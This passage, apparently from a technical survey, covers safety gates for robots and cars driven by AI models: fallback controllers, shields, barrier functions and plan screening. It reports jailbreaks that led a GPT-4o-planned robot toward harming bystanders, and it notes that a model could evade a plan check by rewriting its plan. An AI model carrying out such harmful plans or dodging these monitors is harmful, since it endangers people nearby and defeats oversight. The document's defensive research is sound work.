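| 0.05 | 10 | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Extra candidates reduce refusals, but the motions that replace those refusals mostly fit the plan only when fitting motions are common. When fitting motions are rare, most of the replacements violate the plan. If the controller cannot carry out the plan at all, ten candidates give the judge ten chances to approve a violation by mistake, and some candidates may be particularly likely to cause this error.

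The values 0.9 and 0.1 are optimistic for current judges. When Wu, Tian and colleagues used FOREWARN to accept or reject single motions, it accepted 76% of the good ones and 11% of the bad ones. With unfamiliar task descriptions, it accepted 73% and 22%. At q = 0.3, the first accepted motion would be good 75% of the time with the first pair of rates and 59% with the second. These rates are rough because they come from small tests.

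Having more candidates does compensate for one kind of error, the rejection of good motions, so the designer can use a stricter judge. Suppose a stricter threshold reduces the rate of accepting bad motions (f) from 0.1 to 0.01, but also reduces the rate of accepting good ones (t) from 0.9 to 0.5. If 5% of candidates fit the plan (q = 0.05), the first accepted motion fits 72% of the time instead of 32%. The stricter judge would accept at least one motion in only 30% of cases with ten candidates, but in 83% with fifty.

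Varying the candidates can also help. Kwok and colleagues found that rewording the instruction produced candidates closer to the demonstrated motion than generating the same number of candidates from one wording. A designer could reword the plan in the same way, as long as the gate compares every candidate with the original plan.

Grouping similar motions, as FOREWARN does, also helps when few samples fit the plan. Suppose 5% of the samples fit and form one of six groups. A judge accepts 90% of fitting motions (t = 0.9) and 10% of the others (f = 0.1). If it checks one motion from each group in random order, the first motion it accepts fits the plan 75% of the time, compared with 32% without grouping. Grouping doesn't help if no samples fit, or if the fitting ones are too similar to the others to form their own group.

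### When to stop trying

The formula assumes that q is the same in every scene, but a gate needs more candidates mainly in scenes where the controller performs poorly. In the driving benchmark of Yu and colleagues, 74 of 100 trajectories fitted their plans. That average could have come from two kinds of scene, with q = 0.9 in 80% of them and q = 0.1 in the rest. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a motion accepted on the first try would then fit its plan 96% of the time. The figure would fall to 73% for the third try and 52% for the fifth, because almost all the scenes that reach a fifth try have q = 0.1.

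Iyengar's data on language models show how strong this effect can be. On a set of 128 maths problems, an average of 27% of one model's attempts were correct. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The estimate based on the model's actual success rate on each problem was 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. Adding judges may not help much either, since a third of the wrong answers in another set fooled at least six of eight judges.

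The right number of tries also depends on the damage that a wrong motion can do. Count a fitting motion as a gain of 1, a non-fitting motion as a loss of c, and no motion as 0. Accepting a candidate is worthwhile on average only if

c < qt / ((1 − q)f)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this limit is 3.9 at q = 0.3 and 0.47 at q = 0.05. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies similar penalties to wrong computer programs that pass incomplete tests. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero, even when computing was free. When an arm is carrying a knife, a wrong motion could easily do a hundred times as much harm as a right one does good, so a designer should allow only a few tries unless f is extremely low.

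The judge also needs a way to reject every candidate. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) added a "none of the above" option to FOREWARN's approach and used conformal prediction to decide which options to keep. If several remain, the robot asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its motion. They set the method to keep all the correct options in at least 85% of cases, a guarantee that depends on accurate descriptions of the predicted outcomes. A robot with nobody to ask would have to stop or switch to another controller.

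## Handing control to a fallback controller

When no candidate motion passes the check, the gate still has to send the motors some command. A robot arm with an empty gripper can usually stop, but a car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) needs another controller to take over and bring it to a safe place. The Simplex architecture is the classic design for such a handover, and engineers can prove that it keeps a system safe. But the proof assumes that the switch depends on the system's physical state, and a gate that enforces a plan switches when a motion doesn't match the stated plan.

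### Using a controller that nobody can verify

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents Simplex as a way to upgrade the software of factories and military systems while they run. It describes a line manager who blocked a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. With Simplex, a plant can try a new controller while keeping a trusted one on standby. To demonstrate, the researchers had a computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to put bugs into its control software. The bugs could not degrade the control because a monitor tracked the pendulum's state rather than the program's inner workings.

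Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. If engineers can verify a slow program but not a fast one, they can still run the fast one, use a simple check to confirm that its output is sorted, and run the slow one if it isn't. For a physical system, there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore accepts any command, correct or not, unless it might take the system beyond what the fallback can handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex modern flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. The modern controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

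The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in 2016, after which the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the ground. The system acted on evidence that the aircraft was about to crash and needed no information about what the pilot had intended.

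### How late the switch can come

The monitor can't wait until something has gone wrong. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer save it. The designer needs to know the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R for which

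s ∈ R ⇒ f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

where s is the current state, β(s) is the fallback's command in that state, f gives the state that follows, and U is the set of unsafe states. In words, the fallback's command always leads from one recoverable state to another, and no recoverable state is unsafe. If the fallback takes over anywhere in R, the system therefore stays safe from then on.

For a fallback that only brakes, R follows from the stopping distance. At speed v and braking rate b, the car stops within v²/2b, so the state is recoverable if the free distance d to the nearest obstacle is at least that long. But a command that the monitor accepts now will run until the fallback next has a chance to act. Call this time T. If the command accelerates the car at rate a, the car covers vT + aT²/2 in that time and ends up at speed v + aT. The monitor may accept the command only if

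d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

which becomes d ≥ vT + v²/2b when the car holds its speed.

A car at 15 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 15²/12 = 18.75 metres to stop. The stopping distances in the table also include the distance the car covers during the check. The check times of 0.1 and 3.75 seconds are roughly what the fast decision model and the slower DeepSeek judge needed in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and 0.3 seconds allows for two mismatches in a row with the fast model. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car could still stop for an obstacle 30 metres away.

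| Time before the fallback can act | Distance covered in that time | Total distance needed | Top speed with 30 m free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 20 m | 66 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 4.5 m | 23 m | 62 km/h |
| 3.75 s | 56 m | 75 m | 25 km/h |

With the slow judge, the car covers three times its braking distance before the brakes come on. These figures assume a stationary obstacle, a dry road and brakes that respond immediately, so a real car needs more room.

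### Returning control, and checking the fallback itself

In the original design, the fallback stayed in charge until someone re-enabled the other controller, which is impractical for a car mid-journey. Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control, and their system also retrains the neural controller while the fallback is in charge. They tested it on a simulated rover that steers between twelve round obstacles at up to 0.8 metres per second. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 metres, which leaves enough room to brake and keep a gap of 20 centimetres. The neural controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. If both limits were 0.41 metres, control could switch between the two every tenth of a second.

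The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. The researchers then tested the neural controller alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had reduced the number of runs that would have triggered the fallback from 100 to 8, and increased the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. However, the obstacles never moved and were the same in training and testing.

Phan and colleagues still need a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops this requirement by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs. At every step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback adds a series of commands that should then bring the system to safety. A decision module simulates the whole series. If the series keeps the system permanently safe, the module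 stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or if the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the last series it stored. The system stays safe because it starts with a safe series and replaces it only with another safe one.

In one test, simulated F-16s flew straight at each other from positions around a circle, and the fallback was a neural network designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and the network alone, two passed within 53 metres of each other. Adding the decision module raised the closest distance to 488 metres, above the required 457. The module also kept 15 aircraft apart, but by only about 15 centimetres more than the required distance, which is enough only if the simulation is accurate. The method can allow for errors and disturbances within known limits, but for a car those limits have to include whatever a pedestrian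 might do next.

### When the trigger is a broken plan

A mismatch between plan and motion is a poor indicator of whether the state is recoverable. A car that planned to change lanes but stays in its lane has broken its plan, usually without danger, and a dangerous motion can match its plan. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, a fallback that took over at every real mismatch would have interrupted 19 safe trajectories to stop 7 unsafe ones.

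The alarm can also come too late. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second plans to stop at a red light 40 metres ahead, but its trajectory keeps it at that speed. If the check takes 0.1 seconds, the car still has 38.5 metres left and can stop easily, but if it takes 3.75 seconds, the car is already 16 metres past the stop line.

A plan check is still useful because it can detect harm that the designer didn't include in U. If U contains only collisions, an arm that carries a knife to the dining table instead of the drawer may put it down in front of a child without ever leaving a recoverable state. Likewise, a car may take the wrong exit without ever coming close to another vehicle.

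The two triggers can work together if either one is enough to cause a switch:

switch if f(s, m) ∉ R, or if n ≥ N

where m is the proposed motion up to the next decision, n is the number of mismatches in a row, and N is a limit that the designer sets. Phan and colleagues require the system to switch whenever a command would lead out of R, but it may also switch at other times. The proof of safety therefore survives the addition of a plan check, however inaccurate the judge is. It would not survive a rule that both triggers have to agree, or one that lets a good match between plan and motion cancel a state alarm. An approving judge must never be able to keep the brakes off.

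The proof covers only the states in U, so it treats unnecessary switches to the fallback controller as harmless. On the road, these switches can cause crashes, so the response should depend on which trigger caused the switch.

| | Motion fits the plan | Motion does not fit the plan |
|---|---|---|
| State would stay recoverable | Carry out the motion | Keep to the last approved trajectory and request other motions; after N mismatches, stop gently |
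| State would not stay recoverable | Brake fully | Brake fully |

Following the last approved trajectory also gives a slow judge time to finish, as long as a fast state check runs in the meantime. But with a judge that takes 3.75 seconds, the car would always be following a trajectory that the model computed at least 56 metres back, and the state check would have to detect everything that had changed since then.

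### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rear car covers 22.5 metres before it starts braking. That is more than the 15-metre gap, so the rear car hits the front car even if it then brakes equally hard. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the rear car at 6, the gap never falls below about 8 metres.

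The gentle stop takes 37.5 metres instead of 18.75, but the car often has that much room after a plan alarm because the state trigger has not yet gone off. If it has less, it can start braking gently and let the state trigger apply full braking when the remaining distance requires it. The car then brakes hard only when the alternative is probably worse.

Incidents on public roads show this concern is realistic. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Phoenix in which another vehicle rear-ended a driverless Waymo that had braked and changed lanes after a dog ran into the road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled cars that might drive into motorway construction zones at speed because they either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Neither source attributes these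 problems to a fallback controller, but a fallback that considers only the obstacle ahead could make the same mistakes.

Some systems can't safely stop where they are. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over to the side of the road, a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. In other systems, stopping doesn't undo the harm. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, whose fallback can switch off the insulin pump but can't remove insulin from the patient's blood. Once the patient has received too much, the state is therefore not recoverable, even if the blood sugar is still normal. Freezing a robot arm just after it lets go of a knife doesn't stop the knife from falling. The gate has to check actions like these before they start.

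### Returning control after a plan alarm

The rover gets its neural controller back once it is far enough from the obstacles. Distance is a poor criterion for returning control to a car's model after a plan alarm, because the road may be clear while the model keeps proposing motions that contradict its stated plan. If the model regains control then, it will cause another alarm a moment later. Passengers would feel repeated braking, and drivers behind would find the car unpredictable.

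Phan and colleagues use another return rule that transfers better. In their pancreas study, the system simulates what the neural controller would do next and returns control to it only if it would not trigger the fallback within the next ten time units. A gate could similarly let the model keep generating plans and trajectories without carrying them out, and return control after the two match, say, ten times in a row.

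The judge's false alarms can delay the return of control to the driving model. Suppose the model's motions fit its plans again and the judge's errors are independent. If the judge is Opus 5.5 with lane positions, which wrongly rejected 4 of 74 consistent pairs, the driving model would pass ten checks in a row with probability (70/74)¹⁰, or 57%. With the fast decision model as judge, which wrongly rejected 22, the probability is only 3%, so the fallback would keep control for a long time. Clustered errors would change both figures. But a car that has stopped safely at the roadside has time to use the slower, more accurate judge to decide when to drive on.

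### What carmakers and developers have built

The Mercedes-Benz CLA has an arrangement that resembles Simplex. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an AI system that drives from sensor data while a classical safety system runs in parallel. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang explained at a trade show in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" switches from the learned system, Alpamayo, to a simpler one that uses conventional rules when confidence is low.

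Low confidence is a different trigger from a dangerous state or a broken plan. A designer who relied on it would need a measure of confidence that falls when the model is wrong. The wording of the model's text can't serve as that measure, because Alpamayo-R1's texts sounded equally certain whether the images were clean or noisy.

NVIDIA describes a layer of rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that can accompany Alpamayo and are designed to stay within defined limits. These are closer to the simple, trusted component that Sha had in mind. The final fallback depends on how much the car does by itself. In its safety report, NVIDIA states that a driver-assistance system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while more automated cars must continue safely until they reach a condition of minimal risk. The CLA's system assists a driver, so a person is still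 there if both pieces of software fail, but NVIDIA also sells software for driverless taxis.

*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a separate onboard layer in Waymo's driverless cars that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative model. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself based on AI and monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. It may therefore judge complicated traffic better than fixed rules would. But the Simplex proof requires a decision module that never accepts an unsafe command, and that guarantee is much harder to prove for a learned system than for a braking formula.

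Waymo's cars have another fallback for hardware faults. According to Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo's Backup Systems*, a second computer runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. A fallback also needs working brakes and steering. Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes duplicate braking, steering and power supplies in DRIVE PILOT, an earlier system that drives the car in some conditions. A fallback added only in software depends on the same parts as the controller it replaces.

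In their public accounts, these companies say their systems check the trajectory, the model's confidence, hardware faults and fixed safety rules. None of them describes a system that compares the trajectory with a stated plan. NVIDIA could add this comparison most easily, since Alpamayo already generates a plan and the CLA already has an evaluator that chooses between two controllers.

Recent research proposals also don't use the stated plan to decide when the fallback controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around controllers that use large AI models. The layer intervenes when the system behaves unsafely or violates a constraint. A stated plan could be one of those constraints, but it changes every time the model generates new text, so engineers could not verify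 it before the journey as they would a fixed safety rule.

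## Safety limits that hold whatever the plan says

A robot can state a harmful plan and carry it out exactly. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated robot whose plans came from GPT-4o. They made harmful requests, such as knocking a shelf onto a bystander or blocking an emergency exit, and used an automated program to refine the wording of each one. The attack succeeded in 92% of trials. A gate that only compares motions with the plan would pass every motion that carried out such a plan. Harmful plans can also arise without an attacker. Seven of the 150 driving texts that Yu and colleagues collected proposed an unsafe manoeuvre.

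A robot needs safety limits that don't depend on its plan. A shield checks every motion against fixed safety rules, and a separate program can screen the plan before the robot moves.

### Computing which actions are still safe

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed a shield for programs that learn by trial and error. The designer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a coarse model of the environment, which lists what could happen after each action. A program then treats the situation as a game. The environment may make any move that the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the robot can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does. In state s, the shield allows

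safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow action a lies in W }

For example, a hospital robot is in a corridor one cell wide, with cells numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. There is an alcove beside cell 3, and the robot can't open the door to the left of cell 1. A porter is pushing a bed from the right and can't see the robot. In each turn, the robot moves one cell or stays, and then the bed moves one cell left or stays. The robot can't get past the bed. The rule is G(robot and bed are in different cells).

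The robot is always safe in the alcove. From cell 3 it can get there in one move, so it can keep the rule even if the bed is already in cell 4. From cell 2 it has to go back through cell 3, so the bed must be no closer than cell 5. From cell 1, the bed must be no closer than cell 6. When the robot is in cell 3, the shield therefore allows these moves:

| Position of the bed | Step left | Stay | Step right | Enter the alcove |
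|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cell 5 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Cell 4 | no | no | no | yes |

With the bed in cell 5, the shield blocks a step left even when it fits the robot's plan to fetch towels from cell 1. The step takes the robot away from the bed, but if the bed keeps coming, the robot can't return to the alcove in time, and the bed hits it at the door three turns later.

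The shield would block this step even if the porter was about to stop, because the model allows the bed to keep moving. If the bed could move two cells in one turn, the model would be wrong and the guarantee would no longer hold. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model. They tested it in simple environments, and a kitchen is much harder to model. In one test, a robot on a 9 by 9 grid had to avoid the walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The program computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded learners followed the rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones.

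A shield can also take a ranked list of actions and pass the first safe one. This suits a robot that generates several candidate motions for the same plan. The gate can rank the candidates that fit the plan, and the shield substitutes its own action only if none is safe.

### A speed limit that tightens near an obstacle

A robot arm moves continuously, so a program can't list its positions as cells. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead, which Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) develop in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. The function h gives a number that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For an arm with a knife, h could be the distance from the blade to the nearest person, minus a safety margin. The filter then sends the motors the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

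dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The remaining distance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to how much is left. With α = 10 per second, the blade may approach the person at up to 1 metre per second when h is 10 centimetres, at 0.1 metres per second when h is 1 centimetre, and not at all when h is zero. If the robot starts with h above zero and always satisfies this condition, h never becomes negative.

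However, there may be no command that satisfies the safety condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the condition conflicts with what the motors can do. For example, a car may need to brake harder than its brakes allow. The designer has to prevent this by building the stopping distance into h.

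### Effects on collisions and task success

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, to an existing VLA. A vision-language model identifies the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The filter, which takes only 0.36 milliseconds per command, then keeps the robot's hand away from that obstacle. The researchers tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO household tasks with added obstacles.

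*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a much smaller test on a real robot that follows instructions given in words. The robot's shield uses a laser scanner to detect obstacles and intervened in 7.8% of steps.

| Test | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, all tasks (1,600 episodes) | 83% | 31% | 58% | 68% |
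| AEGIS, long tasks only | 84% | 40% | 54% | 46% |
| Real robot (18 episodes) | 28% | 0% | 61% | 61% |

AEGIS raised the overall success rate because the unshielded arm often knocked over objects, which then hid the ones it needed. The success rate fell on long tasks, though. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the VLA may then behave erratically.

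*Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) indicates that the loss can be larger. Its method, which trains the VLA on the shield's corrections, raised success on two VLAs by 8.5 and 6.9 percentage points over the unshielded models, and by 25.4 and 9.5 points over AEGIS. AEGIS must therefore have lowered success by about 17 and 3 points. The paper attributes such losses to "shield collapse", in which the VLA keeps proposing a motion, the shield keeps correcting it, and the task makes no progress.

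Whether a shield helps or hinders the task also depends on how a collision affects the robot's movement. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and colleagues (2026) tested robots that follow route instructions through simulated buildings. When the simulator let robots slide along whatever they touched, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful journeys included a collision, and a simple shield left the success rate unchanged. When contact stopped the robot instead, the shield raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points and cut the number of steps with collisions by 62% to 98%.

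Separate averages for collisions and success can be misleading, because an arm may finish the task only after hitting something. When Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS for *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, 65% of episodes had no collisions and 63% were successful, but only 47% were both. Their own system, which also guides the arm around the obstacle and back to its original path, achieved both in 50% of episodes. That is only 8 more episodes out of 320 and could easily be chance. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports a larger gain from applying the safety condition while the model generates the motion. On SafeLIBERO, 83% of episodes had no collisions and 82% were successful, compared with 78% and 68% for AEGIS when it controlled only the hand's position.

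Most of the collisions that remain with AEGIS come from perception errors. The vision-language model may name the wrong obstacle, or the cameras may misjudge where an obstacle is. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the filter has the right obstacle and its correct position. The filter also protects only the hand, so the elbow can still hit something.

A shield for a robot arm must also distinguish contact that the task requires from contact that the shield should prevent. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to infer from the instruction which object the arm should pick up and where it should put it. The shield treats everything else as an obstacle, except the surface under the object. It predicts the path of the gripper and whatever it is carrying, and allows the motion only up to the point where either would come too close to an obstacle. If the first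 step is already too close, the arm retreats. With a VLA already trained on safe demonstrations, the shield reduced the share of episodes with violations from 52.6% to 6.1%.

This shield uses text to determine what the arm may touch. If a designer gave it the robot's stated plan instead of the user's instruction, a plan that named the wrong object would remove the protection for that object. The list of permitted contacts should come from the instruction, and no text should be able to add a person to it.

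### Screening the plan itself

A shield that checks distances can't recognise a harmful purpose, but a program that reads the plan may be able to. Ravichandran and colleagues built such a program, RoboGuard, for robots whose plans are lists of commands such as goto(region_2). It works in three steps:

1. Before the robot is used, the designer writes general rules. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.
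2. While the robot runs, a language model applies each rule to the robot's current map of places, objects and people, and writes rules for the present scene in temporal logic. If there is a person in region 2 whom the robot might hit, the rule could be G(¬goto(region_2)), meaning "never go to region 2". This model never receives the user's messages, so a malicious user can't easily manipulate it.
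3. A conventional program checks the plan against these rules. It passes a plan that satisfies them and replaces one that doesn't.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan always satisfies the rules for the scene. They say the replacement follows the original plan as far as the rules allow, but their published algorithm simply returns the safety rules when a plan fails.

The RoboGuard tests covered seven harmful behaviours, with ten wordings of each, in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack. RoboGuard reduced the success rate of the strongest ready-made attack from 92.3% to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. When the attack program had full access to RoboGuard's rules and map, it succeeded in 5.2% of trials. On a real wheeled robot, the attack always worked without RoboGuard and never with it.

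The proof doesn't cover whether the language model writes the right rules, and the failures occurred at that step. In some trials, for example, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one real-world trial, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard generated a rule that kept it away from them. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would not have generated that rule.

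### Accept, reject or ask

SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, starts one stage earlier and screens the user's command before the robot makes a plan. A language model lists possible hazards from the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The system matches each hazard to a template written by people, which contains conditions for preventing it. Fixed rules then determine the decision:

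- SafeGate rejects the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone.
- It defers if important information is missing, if it is unsure about a critical hazard or whether a severe one can be prevented, or if no template covers a hazard. Depending on the reason, it asks the user a question or requests a new template.
- It accepts the command in all other cases.

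Every accepted task has a safety contract, which combines the conditions from the matching templates. Invariants must hold throughout the task, guards must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions stop the robot immediately. If the task is to put a knife in a drawer, an invariant could limit the arm's speed near people. A guard could require the knife to be inside the drawer before the gripper opens, and an abort condition could be a hand within 20 centimetres of the blade.

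A program checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a monitor checks it again during the task. After a violation, the monitor rejects all further actions, so the planner can't override the halt. But freezing in place can cause harm, so the contract should specify a safe way to stop.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with other systems on written commands. SELP is another system that checks plans against logical rules.

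| System | Safe commands accepted (of 83) | Unsafe commands accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 43 | 0 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 |

These results probably overstate SafeGate's performance. The researchers who wrote its first hazard templates also created the test, and RoboGuard had to judge commands although its designers built it to check plans. Even with no errors in 100 unsafe commands, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. SafeGate also deferred on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, where asking was the right response, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. One such command was to bring someone a bottle from the fridge, with no information about its contents.

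In a further test with 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked them all and RoboGuard allowed 28. But this test contained no safe tasks, so a system that rejected everything would have done as well as SafeGate. Obi and colleagues report only qualitative results for the contracts on a real robot.

### When the plan and a safety limit conflict

Let S be the set of motions that the shield currently allows, and C(p) the set of motions that carry out plan p. The robot should choose a motion from

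S ∩ C(p)

which contains the motions that are in both sets. If there are none, it should choose from S alone. It should never choose a motion that is only in C(p).

Barrier functions can express the same priority. Ames and colleagues treat safety as a hard condition and performance as a soft one, so a car on cruise control keeps its set speed only while the gap ahead is safe. Park and colleagues also treat their route around an obstacle as a soft condition. A designer could do the same with a plan, but the robot might then make a safe motion that only roughly follows it. If the plan is strictly binding, the robot must reject that motion just as it would an unsafe one, and either hold a safe position or hand over to a fallback controller.

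Fixed safety limits should have the highest authority, followed by any rules that a language model writes for the present scene, then the stated plan, and finally the controller's own preference. The scene rules may tighten the fixed limits but must not loosen them. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) makes a similar separation, in which experts write the safety rules and a language model learns efficiency rules from past attempts. If the combined rules leave no possible action, LogicGuard keeps only a minimal set written by people. It also drops a rule that the planner tries to break too often. That is reasonable for a rule against wasted effort, but a safety rule must not be dropped because the robot keeps trying to break it.

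The shield should be the last check before the motors. If the plan check came last, it could block an emergency swerve because the plan was to keep the lane. But a correction by the shield can turn a motion that fits the plan into one that doesn't. Moving a knife away from someone's arm might take it over the dining table. The gate should therefore compare the corrected motion with the plan again, but it shouldn't be able to block the correction. If several corrections in a row keep the plan from progressing, the robot should suspend the plan, which would also keep it from getting stuck in the repeated conflict that causes shield collapse.

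After the shield intervenes, the plan on the robot's display may no longer describe what the robot is doing. The robot should report which limit applied, what it is doing now and whether the plan is still active: "Hand too close to the blade. Holding the knife still. Drawer task paused." This message should come from the shield's record, because the VLA might generate a plausible explanation unrelated to the real cause. SafeGate's monitor already records the time, the action and the violated condition. LogicGuard also sends the planner the rule it broke so that the planner can choose a different action.

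### Why a good shield doesn't replace the plan check

A designer with a good shield might reasonably decide not to check motions against the plan. AEGIS adds less than a millisecond to each command, while the fastest judge that Yu and colleagues tested takes about 100 milliseconds. A shield's rules also stay the same when the model generates new text, and they can stop an unsafe motion even if it matches the plan.

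But a shield covers only the hazards that someone has written down. Obi and colleagues call rule-based checks "structurally blind" to everything else. Suppose someone asks a robot for water, and it slowly and carefully hands them a bottle of drain cleaner. A shield that limits speed and prevents collisions would allow every movement. If the stated plan was "pick up the water bottle", comparing the robot's actions with the plan could reveal the wrong object. If the plan was "pick up the drain cleaner", the actions would match it, but a screening program or a person could notice the mistake in the plan before the arm moved.

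The plan can also reveal a wrong purpose. One harmful behaviour in the RoboGuard tests was hiding to watch someone secretly. A robot doing this may move just like one waiting for its next task, so rules about motion would not distinguish the two.

The designer could add a rule against handing anyone drain cleaner, and another after the next incident, but no one can list every dangerous combination of object, place and person in a home. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and limited coverage with strong enforcement. A plan check can cover anything the model puts into words, but the judge makes mistakes and the words may be wrong. A shield enforces its few rules much more reliably.

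For some robots, a shield may be enough. An arm that moves identical boxes behind a fence poses few hazards, sensors can measure most of them, and picking up the wrong box does little harm. A household robot handles knives, medicines and cleaning products, and a motion that looks safe can injure someone if the robot has picked up the wrong item.

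## When and how the robot may change its plan

If a child reaches into a drawer while a robot arm is lowering a knife into it, the shield should stop the knife. Putting the knife in the drawer is then a bad plan, and a gate that kept enforcing it would block the arm from putting the knife anywhere else.

A plan that the model can rewrite at any moment restricts nothing. *Alpamayo-R1* can generate ten plans a second, so a gate that always used the latest text would bind the car to each plan for only a tenth of a second. If the gate blocked a left turn because the plan was to go straight, the model could output "turn left" in its next plan and then turn. The designer therefore has to decide which events justify a new plan.

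### Repeating a step without changing the plan

Shakey, an early mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, was a wheeled vehicle with a push bar and a television camera. One program, STRIPS, planned its actions, and another, PLANEX1, carried them out. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX1 determined whether a plan still applied. For each step i, it computed a kernel, the set of facts that must hold for the rest of the plan to work:

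Kᵢ = (facts that step i needs) ∪ (facts in Kᵢ₊₁ that step i doesn't bring about)

The last kernel contains the facts that make the task complete. Before every action, PLANEX1 searched backwards from the last kernel and carried out the step belonging to the first kernel whose facts all held. For the kitchen arm, the kernels could be:

| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| K₄ | Knife in drawer | None, the task is complete |
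| K₃ | Drawer open, knife in gripper | Put the knife in the drawer |
| K₂ | Drawer open, knife on worktop, gripper empty | Pick up the knife |
| K₁ | Knife on worktop, gripper empty | Open the drawer |

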